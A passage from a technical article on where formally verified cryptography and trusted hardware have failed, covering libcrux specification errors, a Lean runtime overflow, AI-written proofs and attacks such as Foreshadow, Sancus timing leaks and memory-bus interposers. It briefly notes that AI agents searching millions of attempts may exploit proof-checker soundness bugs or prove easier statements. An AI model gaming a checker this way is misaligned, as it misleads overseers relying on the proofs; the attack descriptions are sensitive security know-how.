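ML-KEM saves space by compressing numbers between 0 and 3,328 to a few bits and expanding them again later. To expand a d-bit number x, the standard multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. With whole-number arithmetic, a programmer does this by adding half the divisor before dividing and rounding down:

expand(x) = (3,329·x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ, rounded down

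The F\* specification of decompression added 1,664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹ before dividing by 2ᵈ. The compression function directly above it correctly adds 1,664, because it divides by 3,329 and 1,664 is half of that, rounded down. For d = 4 and x = 1, the standard gives 3,337/16, which rounds down to 208, but the specification gave 4,993/16, which rounds down to 312. For x = 0, the specification gave 104 instead of 0.

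The specification was wrong for every input at ML-KEM's sizes up to 10 bits, and for 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs at 11 bits. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* states that it was wrong for every input at each size ML-KEM uses, which is incorrect for 11 bits.

The Rust code used the right constant. Trying to prove that the code matched the specification would have exposed the error, but the build settings allowed the module connecting the two to be accepted without proof. The wrong constant stayed in the specification from August 2024 until Kobeissi found it in February 2026. The commit that introduced it also omitted a mathematical transformation from the specification of encryption. The Rust code was right here too, as was an English comment above it.

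A false lemma (a statement used as a step in a larger proof) did more direct damage. One function in libcrux unpacks 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095. Its proof relied on a lemma that every result fits into a single bit, 0 or 1. Because that lemma is false, the proof establishes nothing, even if its conclusion is true. Somebody had apparently copied the lemma from the function for 1-bit numbers without changing the bound.

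A full F\* check would have rejected this lemma, but the build system classed the module as slow and by default admitted it without proof. The proof routine for the lemma also accepted everything when F\* ran in its faster, lax mode. Symbolic Software found no automatic test that turned on the full check. The commit that introduced the lemma was meant to replace an admitted step with a real proof, and the project's documentation listed the module as verified for correctness.

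The last of the four mistakes is harder to judge. An F\* file describing Intel's vector instructions defined the product of x and y as x × x. For 3 and 0 this gives 9, but another line in the file states, without proof, that multiplying by 0 gives 0. Together the two lines imply that 9 = 0, and a solver can prove anything from a contradiction, including that faulty code is correct. Symbolic Software concludes that all proofs built on this file are unsound.

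That conclusion goes somewhat too far. The file withholds the definition from the solver and gives it only the unproved statements, which describe real multiplication correctly. A proof that used only those statements could still be right about the processor. The mistake does show that nobody had tried to prove them from the definition, because the attempt would have failed at once.

### Cryspen's account

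*On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (Symbolic Software, 2026) presented Kobeissi's first findings, which concerned only unverified code. Cryspen replied a week later. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) argues that bugs in verified projects have repeatedly appeared in unverified components, such as platform-specific code and wrappers, while large verified components have remained free of bugs.

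Bhargavan's main evidence is HACL\*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use and from which libcrux takes some of its algorithms. It has 245,000 lines of verified F\* code, which tools turn into 135,000 lines of C and assembly, and another 1,800 lines of unverified supporting C code. In nine years of use, its developers twice found bugs in the specifications and had to change both code and proofs. Users more often found bugs in the unverified C code, for example in how it handled byte order.

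Bhargavan wrote of libcrux that "so far, no bugs have been found in the verified code", and asked to hear of any. He took the blame for a bug that Filippo Valsorda had reported in November 2025. Some Arm processors lack an instruction that speeds up the SHA-3 hash function, and libcrux's substitute for that instruction passed the wrong arguments. As a result, the same seed produced different keys on different machines. Bhargavan had tested only on newer processors, which never ran the substitute.

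Symbolic Software responded by reporting the three errors in the ML-KEM specification and proofs, and soon afterwards reported the faulty multiplication in the ML-DSA proofs. The running code was right in all four cases, so Bhargavan's sentence was true if "code" means the Rust program. Symbolic Software (2026) later ran its own tests of ML-KEM implementations, and libcrux passed 54 and failed none. But Bhargavan had counted specification bugs in the record of HACL\*, and by that standard libcrux had at least two. His post also says that all the code must be re-verified before any change is merged, which is hard to reconcile with a build that skipped slow modules.

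Cryspen fixed the two bugs in the ML-DSA verifier on 4 March and credited their discoverer. Bhargavan told The Register that month that "we did not do great with these advisories", according to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that strongly supports Kobeissi. On 25 March Cryspen published its own advisories, with the severity ratings Kobeissi had proposed. According to the flyingpenguin post, F\* checked the proofs for 58.4% of deployed ML-KEM code, and for none of the version tuned for Arm processors. No post title on Cryspen's blog since February suggests a reply to the findings about specifications.

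### Five kinds of boundary failure

Kobeissi sorts the thirteen vulnerabilities into five types. The table follows Red Sky Alliance's summary and adds a bug that fits each description:

| Type of failure | Example from Cryspen's libraries |
|---|---|
| Instructions on some processors do not behave as the model describes | The substitute for an Arm instruction corrupts SHA-3 hashes |
| Code that calls verified functions leaves out a check or mishandles an error | A malformed message crashes the program |
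| The specification is consistent but omits something that users need | Anyone can turn a valid ECDSA signature into a second valid one |
| Code that joins verified functions together contains a simple slip | A signature check tests the previous count instead of the current one |
| The specification or the proof is itself wrong | The rounding constant of 1,664 |

Only the last type could mislead someone who had correctly identified which code was verified and relied only on that code. Users can guard against the other types by testing and reviewing the unverified code, provided the developers say which code that is.

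Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic code, but Amazon managed them better. Amazon claims verification for only portions of its library, runs the proofs automatically on every change, and records in machine-readable form what it has proved for each processor. Faults can still escape verification. The programme of ICMC (2026), a conference on cryptographic modules, includes a talk about a problem that verification missed in mlkem-native, an implementation of ML-KEM that Amazon's library uses.

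Kobeissi also describes a way to audit such projects using only a text editor and command-line tools. The auditor lists the modules that the build admits, compares the constants and bounds in the specification with the published standard, confirms that the solver runs, and checks the public claims against the results. These steps would have caught the wrong constant, the false lemma and the misleading documentation. The audit takes little effort and requires little knowledge of F\*.

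### The translation from Rust to F\*

Even a completed proof covers the F\* version of a program, while computers run the Rust version. If hax translates wrongly, the proof is about a different program. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, examines this step and presents five short programs that compile, pass functional tests and go through hax without a warning, although each contains or could hide a security flaw. F\* fully verified three of the five, which Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* describes in detail:

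- **Overflow:** if an 8-bit addition of 200 and 100 overflows, the F\* model assumes that the program stops, as it does in the builds that developers use for testing. In the builds that users receive, the result silently wraps round to 44. Kobeissi's program does the same with larger numbers in ML-KEM.
- **Assumptions:** a programmer can write a statement that F\* accepts as true without proof. Kobeissi's program sets a bit of a secret key to 1 and then tells F\* that the bit is 0. After this contradiction, F\* accepts any claim about the rest of the function.
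- **Missing definitions:** the ChaCha20 cipher rotates numbers by 16, 12, 8 and 7 bits. hax's library told F\* that a rotation returns a 32-bit number, but not which one. Kobeissi's program is correct, but a weak version with rotations of 15, 11, 7 and 6 bits would have passed the same proof.

Kobeissi wrote these programs to demonstrate the gaps, so they are not evidence of further bugs in libcrux. A reviewer could also find the flaw with the assumption by searching the code for such statements. Symbolic Software accepts that hax gives real assurance for ordinary arithmetic and loops with fixed bounds. It also confirmed by experiment that F\* rejects a function that violates its stated result.

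Some of the gaps arise because hax reads the program at an early stage of compilation. The Rust compiler translates a program through several internal forms, and hax used an early one that does not yet spell out details such as when the program releases memory. Kobeissi wrote that closing these gaps would require a later form. Butterley and Blaudeau (2025) had discussed Aeneas, a tool that already used such a form. According to Cryspen's *This Month in Hax* (2026), hax switched to Aeneas in July for translating programs into the proof assistant Lean, and Cryspen's *hax 0.4* (2026) announced the finished release. Proofs in F\* still depend on the old translation.

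### lean-zip and its round-trip theorem

Lean is also the language of lean-zip, a replacement for the widely used compression library zlib. Ten AI agents wrote the program and its proofs without human help. One of its main theorems covers any data shorter than 2³⁰ bytes, or one gigabyte:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

The compression level sets how much work the program does to shrink the data. The theorem guarantees that compressing a file with lean-zip loses none of its data, which is what users of such a program care about most. But the theorem is a weak specification by itself. Two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy it, because it does not require the compressed data to be smaller or to follow a standard format. It also covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, not the damaged or specially made files an attacker would send.

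The agents' proofs also cover DEFLATE (the compression method used in ZIP files), the Huffman codes it uses to give common symbols short codes, and the CRC32 checksum that detects damaged data. A decompressor that returned its input unchanged could not meet a specification of DEFLATE, because it would leave files compressed by other programs still compressed. The module that reads ZIP archives and extracts their files has no theorems.

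### Fuzzing the verified program

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a blogger's test in April 2026 of how well lean-zip would withstand an attacker. The test used fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and checks for crashes. To conceal that the code had been verified, the blogger removed the theorems and documentation before asking the AI model Claude to find vulnerabilities.

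Claude tested lean-zip with 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 test files by hand, modelled on known attacks against zlib. The fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times and found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but four inputs caused crashes, which revealed two bugs.

One bug was in the unverified archive module. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed data, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the figure against the size of the file. A 156-byte file could list a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and the program would run out of memory and stop. The standard unzip program checks the figure first.

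The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the code, written in C and C++, that every compiled Lean program uses to manage memory and read files. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, because each array begins with 24 bytes of information about itself. It computed this sum with 64-bit numbers, which wrap round to zero at 2⁶⁴. If a file claimed the largest possible size, the sum was

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps round to 23

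The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes, less than the array's header needed, and then tried to read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes from the file into that space. Everything it read landed past the end of the reserved memory. This buffer overflow has the same cause as the failure of Bentley's binary search. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to then, and a fix was awaiting approval when the blogger published the results.

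The absence of memory errors is impressive, but it is better evidence for Lean as a programming language than for lean-zip's proofs. Lean normally requires a proof or a run-time check before a program reads an array element, so even programs without theorems are mostly safe from these errors. The fuzzers tested mainly for crashes and memory faults. A fairer test of the proofs would compare lean-zip's output with zlib's on millions of files, as researchers used Csmith to compare compilers.

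### Proofs too long for anyone to read

AI systems have since written much larger proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and, while doing so, found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental cryptographic library that AI wrote in assembly language for six processor types, with proofs in Lean that each algorithm is correct and runs in constant time.

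*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the most ambitious example, in which the team used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of Signal's main software library. The proofs apply to the machine code that the processor executes, so they don't require trust in the compiler or a translator like hax. They cover the post-quantum handshake and the ratchet, but according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the team verified a small test program for two-person conversations, not the whole library.

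The agents found no new flaws. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes a report that the agents also tried older versions of Signal with known vulnerabilities, identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not be verified. This was a useful control, because the old versions would have passed if the specification had been too weak to exclude known attacks.

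The proof runs to about 6.5 million lines, which nobody needs to read if the checker is sound. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions, more than five times the length of seL4's abstract specification. The wrong constant and the faulty multiplication in libcrux were in this kind of text. Completing a proof exposes such a mistake if the code is right, as it was in libcrux, but not if the code contains the same mistake, which is more likely when the same person or AI system writes both.

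### How reliable are proof checkers?

In Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, a small program called the kernel checks each step of a proof. People, solvers and AI agents may find the proof by any method. Chaudhuri and colleagues accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification, so the agents could not succeed by proving something easier. F\*, by contrast, has no small kernel to recheck the answers of its solver, Z3, so its users have to trust Z3 and the software that translates each problem for it.

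Kernels have bugs too, as Rocq's record and the August 2026 repairs to Lean's checker show. A soundness bug lets a checker accept a false theorem. Such a bug is unlikely to mislead anyone by accident, but AI agents that make millions of attempts and keep whatever the checker accepts are more likely to find one. A good defence is to check the finished proof again with an independently written kernel, because a false proof would then pass only if both kernels had bugs that let it through.

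Some proofs require more calculation than a kernel can do in reasonable time. To prove that 1,000,003 is prime, the kernel can try all possible divisors up to 1,000, working through each division by the rules of logic. For a number with many more digits, this would take far too long. Lean therefore offers a shortcut called `native_decide`, which compiles the test into machine code, runs it and accepts the answer as an axiom.

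The shortcut greatly enlarges the trusted computing base. For an ordinary theorem, the kernel never executes the compiled program, so a bug in the compiler or the runtime matters mainly when somebody runs that program. With `native_decide`, the theorem itself depends on the compiler, the runtime (including the function with the overflow) and any C code that replaces Lean functions for speed. If a bug there made a test wrongly return "true", Lean would accept a false axiom, and anyone could use the resulting contradiction to prove any theorem. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, so a reviewer can see whether a proof used the shortcut and ask for one that the kernel can check alone.

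## Trusted processors: SGX, VRASED and Sancus

A proof about a program helps outsiders only if they can check that a computer is running that program. Trusted execution environments are hardware designed for this purpose. They run code in isolation, usually in a protected region of memory called an enclave, and attest to outsiders which code is running. Even the computer's own operating system should be unable to read or change an enclave's contents. Proposals for hardware that runs only programs proved safe need such a component.

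To attest, the processor typically computes a hash of the enclave's code (a short fingerprint that changes if the code does) and signs it with a secret key. The outsider checks the signature and checks that the hash matches the expected program's. Anyone who steals the key can sign the expected program's hash while running a different program.

### The proof of VRASED

VRASED is an attestation design for sensors and other small devices with a few kilobytes of memory. De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation*, describe how it detects malware:

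1. An outsider, the verifier, sends the device a challenge.
2. Attestation code in the device's read-only memory computes an authentication tag over the challenge and the device's memory, using a secret key.
3. The verifier, who has the same key, checks whether the tag corresponds to a memory without malware.

Malware cannot compute the right tag itself because a small hardware module keeps the key from all other code. The module watches seven of the processor's signals and resets the device if something breaks a rule. One rule, slightly simplified, is

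always: (key is read) and (current instruction is outside the attestation code) → reset

A model checker confirmed that the module obeys such rules in every state it can reach. The code that computes the tag came from the verified library HACL\*. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues then used a theorem prover to combine these results into one theorem about the whole design: no efficient attacker can pass off a compromised device as a clean one with more than negligible probability.

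VRASED assumes an attacker who controls every peripheral with direct memory access and all the device's software except the read-only code. The proof relies on seven axioms, five about the processor and two about the compiler, and excludes physical attacks. The work also exposed a flaw in an earlier design, SMART, whose designers had assumed that interrupts switch off instantly. An attacker could have stolen the key in the short time before interrupts were off.

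Later designs relied on the theorem. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (2019) builds on VRASED to let a device prove that it has run a particular program.

### Interrupts and the proof of Sancus

Sancus adds enclaves to the same kind of small processor, the MSP430. *Nemesis* (2018) showed that interrupts leak information from enclaves in Sancus and in Intel's much larger processors. A processor finishes its current instruction before it responds to an interrupt, so an attacker who sets a timer to interrupt an enclave can learn about that instruction by measuring the delay. If a secret determines whether the instruction takes one cycle or five, the delay reveals the secret.

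In 2020 Matteo Busi and colleagues published a version of Sancus with a defence. The hardware pads the delay so that the attacker's interrupt code always starts after the same number of cycles. It pads again when the enclave resumes, so that timing the rest of the run gives nothing away either. They proved that for any two enclaves M and M′,

indistinguishable without interrupts → indistinguishable with interrupts

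If M and M′ are the same program with different secrets, the theorem means interrupts give an attacker no new way to learn the secret. Programmers still have to prevent ordinary leaks, such as a branch that takes longer for one secret than for another, but they can ignore interrupts. The researchers wrote the proof by hand, and it relies on a description of the processor that is about 35 pages long, according to *Beyond the Surface* (Van Bulck, 2024).

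### "Mind the Gap"

In *Mind the Gap* (2022), Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens attacked both designs. Van Bulck and Piessens had helped to create the interruptible Sancus. The team searched by hand for behaviour that contradicted the proofs' assumptions, then ran attacks on cycle-accurate simulations of the processors. All the attacks violated proven properties. Van Bulck later counted more than 16 mismatches and omissions in the two systems, citing this study and a follow-up.

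Bognar and colleagues name three root causes: differences between model and implementation, attacker abilities missing from the model, and errors in the reasoning. They found seven differences in Sancus, which Busi, Focardi and Luccio (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, list:

| In the model | In the processor |
|---|---|
| No instruction takes more than 6 cycles | One takes 7 |
| Returning from an interrupt does not slow the next instruction | The next instruction takes an extra cycle |
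| An interrupted enclave resumes once | An attacker can resume it repeatedly |
| Interrupt code cannot restart the enclave it interrupted | It can |
| There is only one enclave | There can be several |
| An enclave cannot access unprotected memory | It can |
| An enclave cannot change how interrupts work | It can |

The first difference alone defeats the padding. The hardware pads every instruction to 6 cycles but cannot shorten one that takes 7, so the attacker's code starts late, and the delay reveals which instruction the enclave was executing. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues also give 6 cycles as the maximum for this processor family, so the mistake was easy to make, but measuring every instruction would have caught it.

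An attack through direct memory access uses an ability that the attacker models leave out. A peripheral and the processor share the wires to memory, so a peripheral's request has to wait if the enclave is using memory in the same cycle. By timing its requests, an attacker learns when the enclave uses memory, without reading any of its data. Two branches of equal length can still use memory in different cycles. The Sancus theorem covers timer interrupts but not this channel. VRASED's model lets the attacker read and write data through direct memory access, but not use it to measure time.

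Bognar and colleagues published patches but warn that these fix only the individual flaws, not their root causes, and do not rule out further vulnerabilities. They also caution that VRASED's flaws may affect the designs derived from it. Van Bulck advises keeping formal models but using experiments to guide and refine them.

### Flaws that survived the repairs

Busi and colleagues automated the search with a tool called ALVIE. It runs many short programs on a simulator built from the processor's actual design and works out a state machine that describes everything an attacker can observe. It builds one for each of two values of a secret, with and without interrupts, and compares the four machines. ALVIE found six of the seven differences in the original Sancus but could not look for the seventh because it cannot create multiple enclaves.

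In the repaired version it found two new attacks, both of which depend on the processor resetting itself. Suppose an enclave does one of two things, depending on a secret:

- reset the processor, then wait one cycle
- wait one cycle, then reset the processor

An attacker needs interrupts to tell whether the enclave waits before resetting the processor. If the attacker times an interrupt to arrive during the first instruction, the attacker's code runs only if the enclave waits. In the model, an enclave cannot reset the processor. The other attack works the same way, except that a forbidden memory access causes the reset.

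When ALVIE finds nothing, it provides only statistical assurance. At the settings Busi and colleagues used, they can be 99% confident that a learned machine is right about at least 99% of randomly sampled inputs. For all four machines together, both figures fall to 0.99⁴, or about 96%. Attackers do not choose inputs at random, so the remaining few per cent could include an input that enables an attack. The tool is still valuable because it tests the real design and can check every new version.

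One suggested repair was to follow the model and raise an exception after a forbidden memory access, which passes control to the attacker's code, instead of resetting. But the model was wrong too, as Busi, Degano and colleagues, in *Exceptions Prove the Rule*, discovered in 2024. Their counterexample is an enclave that branches on a secret and then tries to write to forbidden memory:

| Secret | Instructions after the branch | Attacker without interrupts sees | Attacker with a timer interrupt in the first cycle sees |
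|---|---|---|---|
| Not zero | Wait 1 cycle, wait 1 cycle, forbidden write (4 cycles) | Exception after 6 cycles | Interrupt |
| Zero | Forbidden write (6 cycles) | Exception after 6 cycles | Exception |

If the interrupt arrives during the forbidden write, the exception takes priority and the interrupt is never handled. The two cases therefore look different only with interrupts, so the 2020 theorem was false. The published proof contained a reasoning error that experts had missed.

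The repair makes the exception arrive a fixed 6 cycles after the forbidden write begins. The exception then comes after 8 cycles if the secret is nonzero and after 6 if it is zero. The enclave leaks as much as before, but an attacker without interrupts can now see the leak too. The theorem no longer guarantees anything about this enclave, and programmers can find the problem by checking ordinary timing. *Exceptions Prove the Rule* recommends machine-checked proofs, which would very likely have exposed the missing case.

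### Comparing tags too quickly

A correct tag check can still reveal the expected tag through its timing. In an extended version of VRASED, the device checks a tag on the verifier's request before responding. The code originally used C's standard comparison function, which stops at the first wrong byte. An attacker could vary one byte until the comparison took longer, then move to the next.

The developers replaced it with a function that always goes through every byte. Van Dijck, Bognar and Van Bulck found in *Wait a Cycle* that this function also leaks. It skips the remaining comparisons after the first wrong byte, so it finishes sooner when that byte comes earlier. The timing also helps an attacker find each byte by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. For a 32-byte tag, this takes about 32 × 8 = 256 attempts, compared with at most 32 × 256 = 8,192 when testing every value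 of each byte. Three later designs with security proofs, RATA, ACFA and TRAIN, contain copies of the function.

Sancus uses sound cryptography, but its hardware has a similar fault. It compares tags 16 bits at a time and stops at the first difference, so an attacker would need at most 4 × 65,536 attempts (about 262,000) to forge a 64-bit tag, instead of up to 2⁶⁴. Van Dijck and colleagues used the fault to inject forged messages into a distributed application. The regular timing of chips without caches makes small differences easier to measure, although designers had often assumed that such chips were at little risk from timing attacks.

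### Intel SGX and Foreshadow

In 2015, Intel began selling processors with SGX, its system for enclaves. Researchers later produced machine-checked proofs that a model of SGX isolates enclaves from certain kinds of attacker. These proofs do not cover the circuits of Intel's processors.

In 2018 Jo Van Bulck, Marina Minkin and colleagues published Foreshadow, an attack related to Spectre. SGX encrypts enclave data in main memory, but the processor keeps unencrypted copies in its fastest cache. Foreshadow reads them as follows:

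1. The attacker, who controls the operating system, marks a page of the enclave's memory as absent.
2. The attacker's program tries to read that page, which causes a fault.
3. Before the processor handles the fault, it passes the cached secret to the program's next instructions.
4. As in Spectre, those instructions leave a trace of the secret in the cache, which the attacker reads by timing.

The team extracted the attestation key from Intel's own enclave for signing attestations. The key let them make any program look like a genuine enclave. Intel updated the processors' microcode to clear the cache when an enclave stops running, and later fixed the flaw in hardware.

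Intel's newer system, TDX, protects whole virtual machines and has a defence against attackers who interrupt a program after every instruction. In a doctoral dissertation, Wilke describes a bug that kept this defence from switching on. When the defence did switch on, it leaked detailed information about the program's execution path.

### Attacks on the memory bus

The first version of SGX could detect if someone altered encrypted memory or replaced it with an older copy, but it protected only a small amount of memory. To protect hundreds of gigabytes on servers, Intel gave up the check against old copies and adopted deterministic encryption, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. In 2025 three teams exploited such weaknesses with an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module:

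| Attack | Cost of equipment | Memory type | What the attackers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | DDR4 | Unencrypted contents of SGX enclaves; false attestations from AMD's equivalent |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Attestation keys from Intel processors; signing keys from virtual machines protected by AMD |

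WireTap only listens. Alex Seto and colleagues recorded the ciphertexts of known values, then looked for the same ciphertexts while Intel's attestation enclave was signing. This revealed k, a secret number that the signer chooses afresh for each signature. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s, with

s = (h + r·d) / k

where h is the hash of the message, d is the signing key and the arithmetic is modulo a public prime. Everything except k and d is public, so anyone who learns k can compute d = (s·k − h) / r. TEE.fail, by Jalen Chuang and colleagues, extends the method to newer memory.

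Battering RAM, by Jesse De Meulemeester and colleagues, describes an active attack. The interposer behaves normally while the computer starts, then redirects memory requests so that the attacker can capture encrypted data and replay it later. An attacker may not need an interposer, since Wilke reports that brief access to the memory modules was enough to forge AMD's attestation reports.

Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks were outside their threat model. VRASED also excludes them, as a separate problem that standard tamper-resistance techniques could address. One argument for excluding them is that an attacker has to reach each machine in person. This is reasonable for a company worried about malware, but not when customers use enclaves to protect data from the cloud provider that owns the machine. An attacker may also need only one machine, because they can buy a computer, extract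 its attestation key at home and use the key to deceive people anywhere.

### Rowhammer

Ordinary software can trigger some physical effects. A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the chip renews every charge about 15 times a second. Opening a row of cells disturbs the charges in neighbouring rows. In a Rowhammer attack, a program opens the same rows so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip before the chip renews their charges. This breaks the usual assumption that only a write changes memory.

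In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues caused such errors in 110 of 129 memory modules. In some, 139,000 accesses were enough. The following year, researchers at Google used the effect to attack the operating system. They flipped a bit in an address-translation table entry, which let their program write to the table itself and through it to all of memory.

Manufacturers responded with circuits that detect frequent accesses and refresh the neighbouring rows early. Attackers have repeatedly found access patterns that these circuits miss. In 2025 the Phoenix attack flipped bits in all 15 SK Hynix DDR5 modules tested and took control of an ordinary computer in as little as 109 seconds.

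Graphics processors, which run most AI models, are also vulnerable. In the GPUHammer attack of 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto flipped bits in the memory of an Nvidia A6000 and cut an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to under 1% with a single flip. The model stored its weights as 16-bit numbers with a 5-bit exponent. Flipping the exponent's highest bit turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768, which then dominates the rest of the calculation. A proof about the model with its original weights would not apply to the altered model on the chip.

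Nvidia recommended switching on error correction, which repairs single flipped bits but slows some workloads by up to 10%. The original SGX detected flipped bits in enclave memory and locked the processor until someone restarted it. This protected the data, but any program that could cause such a flip could also shut down the machine.

### Newer verified designs

Recent work extends proofs to parts of trusted hardware that earlier proofs left out. Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues (2026), in *Cerisier*, provide the first logic for proving properties of systems that combine trusted, untrusted and attested code. In one example, a client sends a calculation to an enclave through a program that may be malicious. Rousseau and colleagues prove two things:

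- The enclave signs only correct results.
- Whatever the malicious program does, it cannot produce a result that passes attestation unless the enclave's rule for signing allows it.

The client can therefore rely on any result it accepts. Rocq has checked all the proofs, which avoids the kind of slip that spoiled the Sancus theorem. But the proofs take the hardware and firmware as given. Their model of a machine has registers and memory but no clock or cache, so it doesn't cover attacks like Nemesis and Foreshadow. Granite's theorem about a simple processor covers timing but not attestation. A complete guarantee would have to combine the two kinds of proof and would still need an assumption about physical access.

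Large commercial chips pose a different problem, because outsiders cannot see their designs. Fiedler, Häussermann and colleagues (2025), in *Sockeye*, translate the manufacturers' manuals into formal models instead. On the ThunderX-1, a server chip, a controller decides which regions of memory are reserved for secure software. Their tool found an attack in two steps:

1. Ordinary software writes 1 to one of the controller's settings, which opens a region to everyone.
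2. It then overwrites secure memory that lies in this region.

The manual allowed ordinary software to change the settings, and tests on the chip confirmed that it could. Marvell, which now owns the design, found the same fault in current processors and issued a fix. When Fiedler and colleagues changed the model so that only secure software could alter the settings, the tool found no attack within two steps. They extended this result to any number of steps by induction, proving that secure memory is closed to ordinary software at the start and that no single step can open it. They proved security properties for three of the eight platforms. These proofs depend on the manuals being right, and the team found two critical errors in the manuals.

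Some manufacturers now publish the designs of their roots of trust, the components that check the first software a machine runs and sign its attestations. Caliptra, for data centres, and OpenTitan, which Chromebooks use, include physical attacks in their threat models. OpenTitan represents true and false as 0x739 and 0x1d4, which differ in eight bits, so a single flipped bit cannot turn one into the other.

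Open designs can still contain many faults. MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (*MJOLNIR*, 2026) used AI agents to search Caliptra, OpenTitan and a third project, and maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown security-relevant bugs. Some are missing safeguards that an attacker could exploit only with further access. In a test, agents using the strongest model found 17 of 34 known bugs, so finding no bugs this way is weak evidence of security. Manufacturers can correct ordinary firmware after a sale, but a flaw in the circuits or the permanent start-up code stays in every chip already made.

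## What the failures share and where they differ

A guarantee can fail because of an error in the proof, a false mathematical assumption, a wrong specification, a faulty component outside the proof or a gap in the model. Each of these has happened to a system that somebody had proved secure or correct:

| Case | Proved property | What went wrong | Place of failure | Assumption stated beforehand? | Repair |
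|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH, 2009 | Attackers who submit whole packets learn nothing | The server acted on a decrypted length before checking the tag | Model | No | Counter mode, and a model that includes fragments |
| SSH, 2023 | Nobody can delete packets unnoticed | Packet counters were not at zero when encryption began | Model | Only in a longer account by one co-author | Counters reset to zero |
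| Masked AES chip | Values inside the circuit reveal no secrets | Glitches affected power consumption | Model | No | A model with glitches, and registers between steps |
| Quantum key distribution, 2010 | An eavesdropper learns nothing about the key | Bright light gave the eavesdropper control of the detectors | Model | Only in general terms | Protocols that trust no detector |
| OCB2, 2018 | Nobody can forge a message | The proof used a result whose condition OCB2 violates | Proof | No | ISO removed it from its standards |
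| SIKE, 2022 | Breaking it means solving an isogeny problem | The problem turned out to be easy | Mathematical assumption | Yes | None |
| seL4, 2026 | The C code matches its specification | A cache operation failed, which could not happen in the model | Model | Yes | An extra check |
| CompCert, 2011 | The main compiler preserves a program's behaviour | The front end confused signed and unsigned numbers | Outside component | Yes | A proof that covers more of the compiler |
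| libcrux, 2026 | Several modules match their specifications | An unverified interface mixed up byte order, and a specification contained a wrong constant | Outside component; specification | No; the documentation listed unchecked modules as verified | A corrected interface |
| lean-zip, 2026 | Decompression restores the original data | Lean's runtime reserved too little memory | Outside component | Only implicitly | A fix to the runtime |
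| Sancus, 2022–2024 | Interrupts reveal nothing new about an enclave | The processor differed from the model in seven ways, and the proof contained an error | Model; proof | Partly, in a 35-page description of the processor | Patches and a changed design |
| VRASED, 2022 | Malware cannot pass for clean software | Attackers could time memory accesses through peripherals | Model | No | Patches |
| SGX, 2025 | A model of SGX isolates enclaves | Circuit boards on the memory bus revealed keys | Model | Yes; Intel excluded physical attacks | Intel considers the attacks out of scope |

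Eight of the thirteen failures in the table involve a gap in the model. Only seL4's developers and Intel had plainly stated the assumption that failed. In the other six, the assumption was missing, too general to check, or hidden in a long document. The table lists well-known failures rather than a random sample, so it doesn't show how common each kind is.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

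A systematic search gives better evidence of where errors lie. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. Each stores copies of data on several computers and must keep them consistent even when the network is unreliable.

The search took more than eight months. Fonseca and colleagues read the code and specifications, guessed what might go wrong and tested their guesses. One of their tools duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and produced false error messages from the operating system. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They also looked for bugs known from unverified systems.

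They found 16 bugs. Most were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network, the disk and the operating system:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before saving the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool accepted any program if the prover crashed |
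| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Protocols | 0 | – |

The bug in IronFleet's build tool was easy to trigger. The published package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed on startup, and the tool then approved even a program that asserted a falsehood.

To demonstrate the gap in IronFleet's specification, the researchers changed seven lines of code to switch off the protection against repeated requests, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and that their definition of correctness did not include this protection, and they added a comment saying so to the code.

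One of the 11 shim-layer bugs was in code that a tool had generated from Verdi's verified program. A function called itself once for every log entry that a lagging server had missed. If the server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory and crashed the program. Verdi's proof did not cover memory use, just as Bentley's proof of binary search did not cover the limit on the size of integers.

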